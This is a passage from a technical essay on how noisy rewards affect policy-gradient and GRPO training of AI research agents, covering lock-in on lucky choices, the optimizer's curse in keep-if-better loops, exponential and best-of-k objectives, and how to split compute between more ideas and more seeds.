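per run. The term π₂Δ is the real advantage of the best choice. The term (π₁ − π₂)R favours whichever of the two is already ahead, and it is large as long as the policy still spends many runs on bad choices. Both good choices beat the average, but the agent samples the leading one more often and so reinforces it more often.

Suppose an agent has ten choices, where the top two differ by 0.01 and the other eight are worse by 1. Each starts with a 10% probability, and luck then moves the best choice to 9% and the second-best to 11%. In the average update to the best choice's preference relative to the second-best's, the best choice's real advantage contributes 0.0011 and the second-best's lead contributes −0.016. The average update therefore increases the second-best choice's lead, and would do so even if the agent could compute it without noise.

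Lattimore's lower bound uses this case, with two nearly equal good choices and many bad ones. While the policy is still eliminating the bad choices, the lead of one good choice over the other grows exponentially. The part of the lead that comes from Δ and the part that comes from noise grow at the same rate, with a ratio of at most about 2Δ/√η, so waiting longer doesn't help. By the time the bad choices are gone, the policy is nearly certain of one good choice, and the probability that it is the better one is at most about Φ(2Δ/√η). For Δ = 0.01, this limit is 58% with the two-choice learning rate η = Δ and 98% with η = Δ².

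The theorem assumes that noise has a standard deviation of 1 for the two good choices and that the number of choices is at least a constant times log(n/Δ). Regret then grows in proportion to nΔ for any learning rate between a constant times Δ² and a constant divided by the number of choices. With a probability that does not shrink as n grows, the agent loses the small gap on every run. There must be many bad choices so that each loses preference slowly, which gives the early lead time to grow. Lattimore believes that three choices would not be enough, and simulations partly support this.

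A matching guarantee limits regret for k choices to at most order k·log k·log n/η when the learning rate η is at most Δ²/(8 log(2n²)). At the largest allowed learning rate, this upper bound grows as 1/Δ², while the Lai and Robbins lower bound for any learner grows as 1/Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the two differ by a factor of ten, before counting the extra factors of log n and log k.

The constants in the proof are a bigger problem than the rates. For ten choices, Δ = 0.1 and bad choices at a distance of 1, the upper limit on regret falls below the largest possible regret only after about 400 million runs. No research agent will ever make that many runs, so the guarantee is uninformative in practice, though proofs of this kind are often loose and the real behaviour may be much better.

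When all the inferior choices trail the best one by the same gap Δ, a learning rate of order Δ/log n is enough. Unequal gaps are harder to handle. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends the guarantee to ordinary updates after single runs, provided that the learning rate η is below the square of the smallest gap divided by the largest gap, apart from logarithmic factors. This version also allows several choices to tie for best.

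Crashing code makes the gaps in reward very unequal. On the reward scale of Si and colleagues, a crash is more than 300σ below a working proposal, while two working proposals may differ by 0.2σ. Scaling the condition to these numbers gives a limit on η of about 0.2²/300, or 0.00013, compared with 0.2 for two working proposals alone. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If half the proposals crash, that standard deviation is about 150σ, so the updates are 150 times smaller while the crashes last, and the limit on η rises to about 0.02. These numbers do not translate directly into the learning rate of a language model, whose parameters are not separate preferences, but they suggest that the agent is most likely to settle on one working idea by chance in the early phase, when it is mainly learning to write code that runs.

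Baudry and colleagues simulated a case of this type with ten choices, where the best was slightly better than the second and the other eight were much worse. Only learning rates up to 2Δ/k kept the average regret logarithmic. At a learning rate of 5Δ, about 30% of the simulations failed. Final regrets fell into two clusters with very few simulations in between, so hardly any single training run ended near the average.

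### Eventual convergence

These results seem to conflict with a known theorem. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that policy gradient converges to the best choice with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, however large, if rewards are bounded and no two choices have the same average reward.

Updates shrink as the policy nears certainty, which makes lock-in persistent but also keeps it from being permanent. Suppose the policy samples one choice repeatedly. Each update is proportional to the remaining probability of the alternatives, so that probability cannot fall faster than about 1/t, where t is the number of runs. The sum of 1/t over all runs is infinite, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually, and to keep doing so. Mei and colleagues show that this is enough for the average drift to determine the policy's behavior in the long run.

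But 1/t is very little exploration. If the alternatives together have a probability of exactly 1/t, the agent tries them about 2.3 times between run 1,000 and run 10,000, and another 2.3 times before run 100,000. Mei and colleagues found the same thing in simulations with four choices, which had average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and noise of 0.1. They did ten simulations of a million runs each at every learning rate. At η = 1 and η = 10, all ten converged quickly. At η = 100 one was still far from the best choice at the end, and at η = 1,000 three were. For the top two choices Δ/σ² is 15, so the failures occurred where the two-choice threshold would suggest.

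Policy gradient can converge eventually and still have linear regret over n runs. Mei and colleagues show convergence on a fixed problem as the number of runs goes to infinity. Lattimore instead chooses n first, then constructs a problem that policy gradient has not solved after n runs, with more choices for larger n.

Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, appear to contradict Lattimore more directly. They study the same diffusion model and prove convergence at any constant learning rate η, again assuming no ties. They also prove that regret grows only logarithmically if η is below 2Δ/(kσ²), a threshold that is linear rather than quadratic in Δ. For two choices, this threshold is again Δ/σ².

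The results are compatible because the constant in the logarithmic bound grows exponentially with the number of choices. With ten choices, σ = 1, gaps of 0.1 and 1, and a learning rate at half the limit, the constant is about 4 × 10¹⁴. Regret cannot exceed 1 per run in this example, so for the first 400 trillion runs the bound holds even for an agent that learns nothing. Lattimore's construction, where the number of choices grows with log n, is also consistent with the bound. Jia and Ouyang warn that convergence at every learning rate does not imply logarithmic regret at every learning rate, because rare bad paths can dominate the average.

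The finite-time results are the relevant ones for an agent that can run only a few thousand experiments. Mei and colleagues and Lattimore both suggest trying to avoid lock-in by starting with a small learning rate and increasing it later. Small steps matter mainly at the beginning, while a choice can still gain a lead by luck. It is hard to know when that phase is over, because the agent cannot observe whether the leading choice is the best one.

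### Baselines that are too low

The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it does affect lock-in. If the baseline is below most scores, almost every sampled choice gets a positive advantage, and the update makes the policy more likely to repeat that choice. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. With a high baseline, most sampled choices lose probability and the policy keeps trying alternatives.

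The usual argument for a good baseline is that it reduces variance, so Chung and colleagues compared baselines with equal variance. They gave a policy three choices with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started it with a 0.6% probability of picking the best choice and an 88% probability of picking the worst. One baseline was 0.5 above the variance-minimizing value and the other was 0.5 below it, so both had the same variance. With the high baseline, all 15 simulations ended at the best choice. Some simulations with the low baseline ended at the choice worth 0.7, as did some with the minimum-variance baseline.

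These rewards contained no noise, so the lock-in came only from which choices the policy happened to sample. In an even simpler test, with two choices worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, the policy ended at the worthless choice in 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 simulations for three increasing step sizes.

Both tests used natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled choice. This removes the shrinking steps that guarantee the policy eventually escapes a wrong choice, and Chung and colleagues prove that the policy can then repeat that choice forever. Ordinary policy gradient eventually escapes in the two-choice problem, but they found that it can still be stuck for a long time when the baseline is negative.

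GRPO's group mean follows the policy's current average, so it avoids the worst of this. But a research agent could easily end up with a low baseline if each experiment is rewarded for its improvement over the original code, which seems a natural choice. Once most proposals beat that code by 0.03, with seed noise of 0.01, every proposal gets an advantage of about three standard deviations of the noise, and the policy reinforces whatever it samples. The learning-rate threshold also falls, because in Baudry and colleagues' analysis it is limited by the average squared reward after subtracting any baseline, which here is ten times the variance of the noise.

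Chung and colleagues attribute the problem to the policy generating its own training data. They propose sampling from a separate distribution that gives every choice a minimum probability, and correcting the updates for the difference. The policy then converges to the best choice with any bounded baseline, provided that the minimum probability falls more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of runs. After 10,000 runs, the minimum is still about 1% per choice, which is feasible with ten choices but impossible with thousands. A bonus for randomness in the policy is less demanding, but it prevents the policy from settling fully on the best choice.

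### Training on random rewards

An agent that compares equally good proposals is training on pure noise. In 2025, Shao and colleagues did this deliberately by training language models on random rewards. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the gains were mainly in models of the Qwen family. They attribute such gains to a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. A model with lower entropy gives its most probable answer more often, which raises its score if that answer tends to be right.

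In the random walk with no drift, the average update was zero, but with GRPO's clipping it no longer is. GRPO samples a batch from the current policy and then takes several steps on it, tracking the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. It stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the ratio goes above an upper limit, and stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below a lower limit.

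Suppose the limits are 1.2 and 0.8. A token at 90% can never reach the upper limit, because its probability cannot rise by 20%. A token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%, after a small change in preference. The upper limit therefore mostly cancels increases for rare tokens. The lower limit also stops rare tokens sooner than common ones, but there it cancels decreases and so protects them. With random rewards, increases and decreases would balance without clipping, so each limit leaves a bias behind. For natural policy gradient, Park and colleagues derive a change in entropy proportional to

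P_low · (S_low − H) − P_high · (S_high − H),

where P_low and P_high are the probabilities of being beyond the lower and upper limits, H is the entropy, and S_low and S_high are the average values of −log π for the tokens beyond each limit. Rare tokens have a large −log π, so the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it.

The derivation treats the policy as a table with one preference per token and holds for small steps. The signs also depend on most of the probability being in a few tokens, as it is in pretrained language models. Park and colleagues find that entropy falls under random rewards in many model families, not only Qwen, and that changing the two limits controls entropy in ordinary training on mathematics. An earlier method, DAPO, raises only the upper limit, and their result implies that tightening the lower one should also help.

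A research agent is close to this situation when d is small, because its advantages are then almost entirely noise, and a small but steady push from clipping may well outweigh the signal. Averaging over more seeds would not remove the push, because it comes from the update rule. The experiments with random rewards also show that a rising score during training does not prove that the rewards contained any information about the choices.

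### Collapse without noise

A policy can also lose its variety when rewards are perfectly accurate, because expected reward includes no bonus for keeping alternatives. If one choice is better than the rest by any margin, the policy that maximizes expected reward always picks it. This collapse is the correct solution to the stated problem, even if the researcher wanted a range of ideas.

Setting Δ = 0 in Lattimore's formula for the top two choices leaves η(π₁ − π₂)R, so the update always favours the more probable choice, even when the two are equally good. Suppose two equally good proposals start at 6% and 4%, and a worse one has the remaining 90%. If the policy follows the exact gradient in small steps, with no noise, the two good proposals are at about 91.5% and 7.5% by the time the worse one has fallen to 1%. The ratio between them has grown from 1.5 to about 12, only because the model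 wrote one of them slightly more often at the start.

If the proposal at 4% were very slightly better, it would first lose most of its share in the same way and then recover slowly. Lattimore's guarantee for small learning rates does not cover this case because it assumes that all choices start with equal probability, which is never true of a pretrained language model. A smaller learning rate or more seeds per proposal would reduce the influence of luck, but familiar ideas would still start with higher probability.

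Repeating the training can distinguish the two explanations. If the exact gradient causes the collapse, training again from the same model with fresh seeds should produce the same favourite, which should be one of the good ideas that the untrained model already proposed most often. If noise causes it, the favourite should change between runs. A single run cannot distinguish the two causes, so the narrowing that Si and colleagues saw in their trained agent is not, by itself, evidence of lock-in on lucky seeds.

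## What changes when the learner pursues the best result instead of the average

People who run a research agent usually want one good recipe and care little how the other experiments scored. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) defines a discovery as a solution that scores higher than every known one. By that standard, a policy with a very low average reward still succeeds if it beats the record once.

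Under the average-reward objective, a policy may or may not settle on a choice that scored well by luck. A learner that keeps the highest score selects for luck at every step, because noise has usually inflated the highest of many scores.

### The best of 128 runs

In Si and colleagues' nanoGPT task, each update uses 128 ideas with one score each. If all 128 were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6σ above the mean on average. With σ = 0.01, the winner would seem to lower the loss by 0.026, thirteen times the true gap in the running example. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of runs: about 1.0σ for the best of four, 1.8σ for the best of 16 and 4.1σ for the best of 25,600.

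Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When someone picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are equally good, and the one with the highest estimate on average looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. The effect weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler corrected some simulated figures in 2007, but this result still held.

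### Shrinking the winner's score

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of the estimates, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. Suppose the true effects of an agent's proposals follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. If we measure effects and scores from the average proposal, then

E[true effect | score] = score · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between ideas. With τ = 0.002 and σ = 0.01, it is about 0.04. The highest of 128 scores is then about 0.0265 above average, but the idea that earned it is expected to be only about 0.001 better than average. The best of the 128 ideas is about 0.005 better than average, so picking the top-scoring idea achieves about a fifth of the possible gain.

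If every idea has the same seed noise, picking the top score is still the best use of those 128 runs, because shrinkage multiplies all scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Unequal noise can change the order. For an idea with seed noise of 0.02, the factor is 0.01, so a score of 0.05 implies a gain of 0.0005, half the gain implied by a score of 0.0265 for an ordinary idea.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested shrinkage on Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, and the best-scoring one replaces the current version if it scores higher. The noise comes from using a small set of test questions rather than from random seeds, but selection inflates scores in the same way. With 16 questions, the winners' average lead over the other versions was 5.0 points larger on those questions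 than on held-out ones. Shrinkage brought the average lead within 0.6 points of the held-out value.

Shrinkage requires an estimate of τ, which Hu and Tang get by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores. As with the task filter in Section 3, this estimate takes far more than 128 runs when effects are as small as in the running example.

The result also depends on the ideas' true gains being normally distributed. Suppose instead that one idea in a hundred lowers the loss by 0.03 and the rest do nothing. An idea that scores 0.026 then has about a 21% chance of being one of the rare ones, and its expected gain is about 0.006, six times the figure above. So an agent looking for rare breakthroughs has a good reason to rerun its top-scoring idea before dismissing it.

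### A keep-if-better loop

The simplest research loops apply no correction. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let a language model run about 100 experiments on a vision transformer, one at a time, over ten weeks. The agent kept a change if its result beat the current best and otherwise reverted the code.

Such a loop accepts changes as improvements even when none has any true effect. In that case, run number n sets a new record with probability 1/n, so 100 experiments produce about four accepted changes. Each record also makes the next proposal harder to accept. Suppose the champion's recorded score is 0.026 too good, which is the expected error after trying 128 equally good ideas. A change that truly lowers the loss by 0.002 then needs a run 2.4σ better than its own average, which happens 0.8% of the time. Even a change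 that lowers it by 0.01 would be accepted only about 5% of the time.

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent made little progress over several dozen experiments. Luck could have inflated its best score, making that score hard to beat, or the agent could have run short of good ideas. The evidence points more towards a shortage of ideas, because progress resumed around the time the agent got access to the research literature, though other things changed too.

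### Champion pollution in AutoScientists

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) uses the term *champion pollution* for the damage done when a candidate becomes champion because of a lucky score. In this system, a team of language-model agents builds on one shared champion, so a mistaken promotion distorts every later comparison. The system accepts a candidate at once if it beats the champion by more than 2σ, but one with a smaller lead must beat the champion again on a second seed.

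One of Gao and colleagues' tasks uses five-minute training runs of a small language model. They roughly estimate its seed noise at 0.0007 bits per byte from reruns of five configurations, and at 0.0010 from seven pairs of runs. If the pairs came from the rule's own reruns, selection may explain part of why the second estimate is higher. The rule reruns a candidate only if its first run looked good, and when most candidates are actually worse than the champion, those first runs are unusually lucky.

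The table gives the calculated chance that each rule accepts a candidate when σ = 0.01, both when the champion's recorded score is accurate and when it is 0.026 too good.

| Candidate's true effect on the loss | Keep if better, accurate champion | Second-seed rule, accurate champion | Keep if better, lucky champion | Second-seed rule, lucky champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 worse | 16% | 2.6% | 0.02% | almost 0 |
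| 0.002 worse | 42% | 19% | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| 0.002 better | 58% | 35% | 0.8% | 0.007% |
| 0.01 better | 84% | 73% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.03 better | 99.9% | 99.8% | 66% | 45% |

When the champion's score is accurate, rerunning the candidate with a second seed removes most of the clearly harmful changes but far fewer of the slightly harmful ones. When luck has inflated the champion's score, the second seed makes real improvements even harder to accept, because the rule reruns the candidate and not the champion. However, the rule also makes such an inflated score less likely.

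In one run of 75 experiments, the rule blocked only one promotion, that of a shorter attention window that gave conflicting results with two seeds. Gao and colleagues tested their system with other parts removed but not without this rule, so its effect on the final score is unknown. Three of the seven improvements in that run lowered the score by only 0.0004 to 0.0006, which is less than the seed noise and could easily be luck, but the total improvement of 0.017 is too large to be easily explained that way.

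Another run started from a champion produced by 50 earlier experiments and accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, though one of the seven only recalibrated the champion's own score. The total gain was 0.0047. The luckiest of 94 equally good runs would gain only about 0.002, so most of this progress was probably real too.

### When a lucky champion does little harm

Hu and Tang compared acceptance rules in a preregistered experiment. In keep-if-better loops, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy when the loop used 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it used 256. Yet neither of the stricter rules they tested there beat keep-if-better over whole runs. Drawing new questions every round did not raise the final gain either, though they tried this in only one setting with three seeds.

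One possible reason is that most proposals are harmful. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the new instructions improved on the current one. Suppose the average proposal is worse than the champion by m, and true effects vary around that average with standard deviation τ. If the champion's true average is known, the best rule accepts a candidate only when its measured gain exceeds

m · σ²/τ².

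With m = 0.001, τ = 0.002 and σ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.025. If the champion's recorded score is 0.026 too good by chance, requiring candidates to beat that score imposes almost the same threshold. But if effects are larger (τ = 0.01), the right threshold is only 0.001, and most of the real improvements would be rejected for not beating the champion's recorded score.

Retesting the current best candidate corrects the score that new candidates must beat, because the new score played no part in the selection. In simulations in *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), retesting the current best once per round was best or tied for best in all 18 settings. Hu and Tang removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain by scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions, but a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points.

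Searches that keep an archive of solutions can also favour lucky solutions. Evolutionary search, which Si and colleagues also tried on their research tasks, builds new proposals from earlier successful ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues rate a stored solution by the best score among the attempts that started from it, whereas earlier methods used the average. With noisy scores, that rating rises by about 0.7σ between the fourth and the sixteenth attempt even if the attempts get no better. Their search also gives a bonus to rarely used solutions, which counteracts this effect.

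### Exponential objectives

A training objective can also favour the highest scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, on a single problem for 50 updates of 512 attempts each. Their objective gives high rewards exponentially more weight. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes it, for a fixed starting point, as

J = (1/β) · log E[exp(β·r)],

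where r is the reward and β sets how strongly high rewards count. For β near zero, J is the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. For a choice with average reward μ and normally distributed seed noise,

J = μ + βσ²/2.

The second term is a bonus for noise. Suppose one choice is worse by 0.002 on average but has seed noise of 0.02, while the better choice has seed noise of 0.01. The noisier choice's bonus is larger by β × 0.00015, so the learner prefers the worse choice once β exceeds about 13. Even β = 13 is a mild preference for high scores, since a run 0.01 above average counts only 14% more than an average one.

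Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no constant β that worked well across tasks. Instead, they raise β for each group of attempts until the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from equal weights reaches ln 2. For roughly normal scores with standard deviation s, this gives β ≈ 1.18/s. For s between 0.01 and 0.02, β is between 59 and 118, at least four times the value at which the worse choice wins. As with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a group whose scores differ only by seed noise still produces a full-sized update. In a group of 64, the luckiest run gets an advantage of about 7, compared with about 2.3 under GRPO.

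When all choices are equally noisy, the bonus cancels and the average update points the right way. But the update then relies on a few high scores and becomes less precise. The number of runs needed for the same reliability grows by a factor of

(exp(β²σ²) − 1)/(β²σ²),

which is about 2.2 at βσ = 1.18. With 128 runs at d = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the chance that an update goes in the right direction falls from 87% to about 78%.

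Averaging each choice over several seeds before applying the exponential reduces the bonus in proportion to the number of seeds. With four seeds, the worse choice in the example wins only when β is above about 53. The adaptive method would undo part of this reduction, because it raises β when the spread of the scores falls.

### Best-of-k objectives

Another way to favour high scores is to reward the best of k attempts. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study this objective as max@k, which is the expected maximum reward among k independent samples from the policy. For pass/fail rewards, max@k equals pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

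For a policy that always makes the same choice, max@k equals μ plus σ times the average maximum of k standard normal draws, which is 0.56 for k = 2. The σ term is therefore 0.0056 larger for the choice with seed noise of 0.02 than for the choice with 0.01, so the noisier choice has the higher max@2 even though its mean is 0.002 lower.

Matrenok and colleagues prove that, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training on max@k has the same optimal policy as ordinary training on a transformed reward. The transformation multiplies small differences near a given score by k·F^(k−1), where F is the share of the optimal policy's rewards below that score. With k = 4, this factor is 0.5 at the median and 4 at the top. With k = 16, it is about 0.0005 at the median and 16 at the top, so nearly all the learning comes from the highest scores. In the running example at p = 0.5, the highest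 of 16 scores comes from the better choice only about 59% of the time.

Proponents of best-of-k objectives argue that they preserve some of the variety that ordinary training tends to remove. Matrenok and colleagues show that pass@k puts less weight on tasks the model solves reliably and more on tasks where it rarely succeeds. They also cite Walder and Karkhanis (2025), who found that raising k during training preserved more variety and restarted learning on difficult tasks. This would be valuable for a research agent that keeps proposing the same two families of ideas. But Matrenok and colleagues' own experiments use mathematics and programming problems, where a checker normally gives the same answer the same verdict every time.

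### Nearly exact scores

Preferring more varied ideas is right when the variance comes from true differences between ideas rather than noise. Suppose scores contain no noise, and one family of ideas is worse by 0.002 on average but has true effects with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.01 for a second family. The best of 64 ideas from the first family is about 0.045 better than the second family's average, while the best of 64 from the second is only about 0.023 better than that average. The failures waste only compute because the agent keeps the best idea.

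The numbers are the same as in the exponential example, where favouring the noisy choice was a mistake. Both objectives depend on the total spread of the scores, so they cannot separate τ from σ. With τ = 0.002 and σ = 0.01, about 96% of the exponential bonus comes from noise.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues mostly worked on problems with small σ. In mathematics, their reward is a bound computed directly from a construction, so the same construction always gets the same reward. In programming contests, they scored each program on 150 fixed test cases, and rerunning a program on them adds little noise. A program can still score well on those cases by chance, so they took the final score from the contest's hidden tests.

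The reward for a GPU program, or kernel, depends on its running time averaged over many iterations. Ten trials of the learner's best kernel on an NVIDIA B200 GPU imply a standard deviation of about 1%. With that much noise, if 25,600 kernels were equally fast, the one that measured fastest would look about 4% faster than it is. On the H100, the learner's kernel took 1,161 microseconds, 15% less than the best human entry's 1,371. The official leaderboard also timed the kernel afresh, which removes the selection bias.

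The exponential objective clearly helped on this task. With the same search method, the best kernel took 1,203 microseconds after training with the adaptive β, 1,986 after training on average reward and 2,061 without training. These differences are far larger than the timing noise, but the comparison seems to use one training run per method, and the variation between training runs could be much larger than that noise.

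On another kernel task, the differences were about as small as the noise. Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed their kernels on three AMD machines. Their fastest kernel on each machine took 1,669, 1,706 and 1,671 microseconds, compared with 1,654, 1,689 and 1,669 for the top human entry, and most of the 95% intervals were about ±20 microseconds. A different one of their kernels was fastest on each machine, and none was significantly faster than the human entry. They had trained on a different type of GPU, so a systematic mismatch may also have contributed.

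## How to divide a fixed compute budget between more choices and more seeds

Running a research choice with several seeds gives a more precise score, but each repeat uses a run that could have tested another choice. With 128 runs, an agent can test 128 choices once or 16 choices eight times. For a plain policy-gradient update, the better plan depends mainly on how much compute it takes to generate a choice. Repeats help much more when the agent keeps only the best result.

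### The best number of seeds per choice

Suppose writing the idea for each choice and turning it into working code takes a fixed amount of compute c₁, and each run takes c₂. Testing one choice with m seeds then takes c₁ + m·c₂, so a budget B is enough for K = B/(c₁ + m·c₂) choices.

Let V be the variance of the true average scores among the choices the policy samples. Seed noise adds σ²/m to the variance of a choice's measured average. If the size of a choice's gradient is unrelated to its score, and the average update is small compared with the scatter, the variance of an update from K choices is proportional to

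(V + σ²/m)/K = (V + σ²/m)(c₁ + m·c₂)/B.

Only two terms of this product depend on m. The term V·c₂·m grows with m because repeats leave room for fewer choices, while σ²·c₁/m shrinks because more runs share the cost of each proposal. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √(σ²c₁/(V·c₂)).

Suppose V = 0.01σ², so that with σ = 0.01 the ideas' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.001. If a proposal takes half as much compute as a run, the best m is √50, or about seven.

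| Seeds per choice | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at equal budget, relative to one seed | 100% | 84% | 77% | 76% | 79% | 100% |

Seven seeds per choice therefore give the same precision as one seed per choice with about a quarter less compute. Anything from four to 16 seeds does almost as well.

Running more seeds per choice saves compute only by reducing the number of proposals needed. In this example, a proposal accounts for a third of the compute in a single-run test, so the saving can't exceed a third. If a proposal takes a twentieth of the compute of a run, the best m is about two and saves only 1%. If proposals take no compute, the variance is proportional to V·m + σ², and one seed per choice is best however noisy the scores are.

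Si and colleagues ran each idea once, which was probably close to the best choice for a plain update. A run took 3.3 GPU-hours, and drafting ten versions of the code with a language model should take far less than half that compute. The fixed compute per idea would be higher for ideas that need long debugging or their own tuning.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a more general rule. If a reward that takes compute c has noise variance σ²(c), the best c minimizes c·σ²(c). Under plain averaging, σ²(c) is proportional to 1/c, so the product is constant and repeats neither help nor hurt. If some variance remains however much compute is used, the rewards that take the least compute are best. V is variance of this kind, because repeating a choice does not reduce the differences between choices.

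Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many measurements to take from each patient. In an example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, each patient costs 60, each measurement costs 10, and the formula gives 3.74 measurements per patient. The total cost is 12,180 with one measurement per patient, 9,120 with two and 8,400 with four, so most of the saving comes from the second measurement.

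V tends to fall as an agent stops proposing bad ideas. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that scores in robot-control tasks varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of cases. Within the best quarter of settings, the two were about equal (V ≈ σ²). Even then, if c₁ is half of c₂, the formula gives fewer than one seed, so a plain update still needs no repeats. Repeats become worthwhile only when V is well below σ².

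### Normalization, clipping and picking the winner

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which fixes the size of an update, so averaging over seeds increases the part of the update that comes from true differences. In the example with V = 0.01σ², seven seeds make that part about 2.6 times larger. In Section 3's highly tuned codebase, ten seeds would raise the share of reward variance due to true effects from 8% to 47%.

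This matters when the update includes effects besides signal and random noise. Clipping can push the policy towards lower entropy, and a penalty may pull it back towards its starting model. Both effects accumulate over updates, as the signal does, so making more updates from single runs does not change their strength relative to the signal. Averaging over seven seeds makes the signal 2.6 times stronger relative to both. Researchers could weaken the penalty, but clipping is harder to give up because it limits how far one batch can move the policy.

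The best way to divide the budget changes even more when the goal is to pick the best idea. Suppose the true effects of an agent's ideas have a standard deviation of 0.002, seed noise is 0.01, and proposing ideas uses none of the 128-run budget. The table gives the expected improvement of the top-scoring idea over the average idea.

| Plan | True improvement | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|
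| 128 ideas, 1 seed | 0.0010 | 0.026 |
| 32 ideas, 4 seeds | 0.0015 | 0.011 |
| 16 ideas, 8 seeds | 0.0017 | 0.007 |
| 8 ideas, 16 seeds | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 4 ideas, 32 seeds | 0.0015 | 0.003 |

With 8 to 16 seeds per idea, the winner is about 75% better than with one. But for a plain policy-gradient update under the same assumptions, eight seeds would increase the variance by 27%. The update already averages out noise across all 128 scores, while the noise in the winner's score is reduced only by running more seeds of that idea.

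The table assumes normally distributed effects. If instead one idea in a hundred lowers the loss by 0.03 and the rest do nothing, trying more ideas with fewer seeds each is better. The winner is one of the good ideas roughly 55% of the time with 128 ideas and one seed each, but only 15% of the time with 16 ideas and eight seeds each, because most sets of 16 contain no good idea.

Evolutionary search involves the same choice. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) compares two extreme ways to divide 1,024 evaluations, which are to evaluate 1,024 candidates once each or four candidates 256 times each. According to the paper, relying on large populations is doubtful as a general method because the result depends too much on the problem.

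### Measured splits between precision and search

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such a split in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, using a method that improves a language model's prompt with at most 250 calls to the model. The noise in this setting comes mainly from the choice of test questions. The method uses 16 calls to measure the standard deviation of scores between questions, then sets the number of questions so that a prompt's average score has a standard error of about 0.1. It tries two new prompts per step, so the budget allows 11 steps with ten questions per prompt but only four with 25.

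Adjusting the number of questions to the measured noise gave an average score of 71.6% on seven tasks, compared with 69.8% for a fixed 20 questions. Most of the gain came from HotpotQA, which improved by 8.2 points, while the other six tasks improved by 0.6 points on average. The method used ten questions, the minimum, in all three HotpotQA runs, so it did better there by testing more prompts less precisely.

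More precision can also slow learning. *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2025) varied the number of evaluation runs used to judge policy updates for a simulated hopping robot. With 10 to 20 runs, noise caused spurious updates. Learning was best with 50 to 100 runs and slower with 200.

### Averaging over graders in GRPO

In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of averaging within GRPO. They trained language models to recommend 20 titles in response to Reddit users' requests for films, books or music. In the film data, about five people had replied to each request, usually with different suggestions. The standard method picks one of these people at random and rewards only the titles that person named. This random choice caused 85% of the variance in the advantages.

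They then averaged the reward over more people, either keeping the advantages on one fixed scale or dividing them by each group's standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of people's suggestions that the trained two-billion-parameter model found.

| People averaged | 1 | 2 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | 23.52 | 24.00 | 24.67 | 24.86 |
| Divided by each group's standard deviation | 24.00 | 24.26 | 24.65 | 23.68 |

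On the fixed scale, the score rose steadily as noise fell. Dividing by the standard deviation removed the benefit of averaging over everyone, since a list that matches a title named by only one of 40 people can then still get a full-sized advantage. Normalizing each person's advantages before averaging, rather than after, raised test scores by 0.93 points. The drop also disappeared when the researchers sampled every request equally instead of favouring requests with many replies.

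Their final method rewards any title that at least one person named. It needed 25% to 53% as many updates to reach the score the standard method reached after 2,000. When both methods trained until they stopped improving, their test scores were similar, so pooling the replies mainly made learning faster.

The extra replies required almost no additional compute because they were already in the data, and each update took only 4% to 11% longer. In the allocation formula, c₂ is therefore close to zero, so the best m is as large as possible. A research agent, however, needs a whole training run to get another score. If each reply had required that much compute, using all five would have multiplied the total by about five, while the method saved only a factor of two to four.

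### Larger groups and smaller learning rates

Larger groups average more runs before each update, and a smaller learning rate averages them over more updates. Both reduce the risk of lock-in, but the policy learns more slowly per run. For two choices, the largest safe learning rate η is about Δ/σ². Average progress per run is proportional to ηΔ, which is about Δ²/σ² at that rate, so learning safely still takes a number of runs proportional to σ²/Δ².

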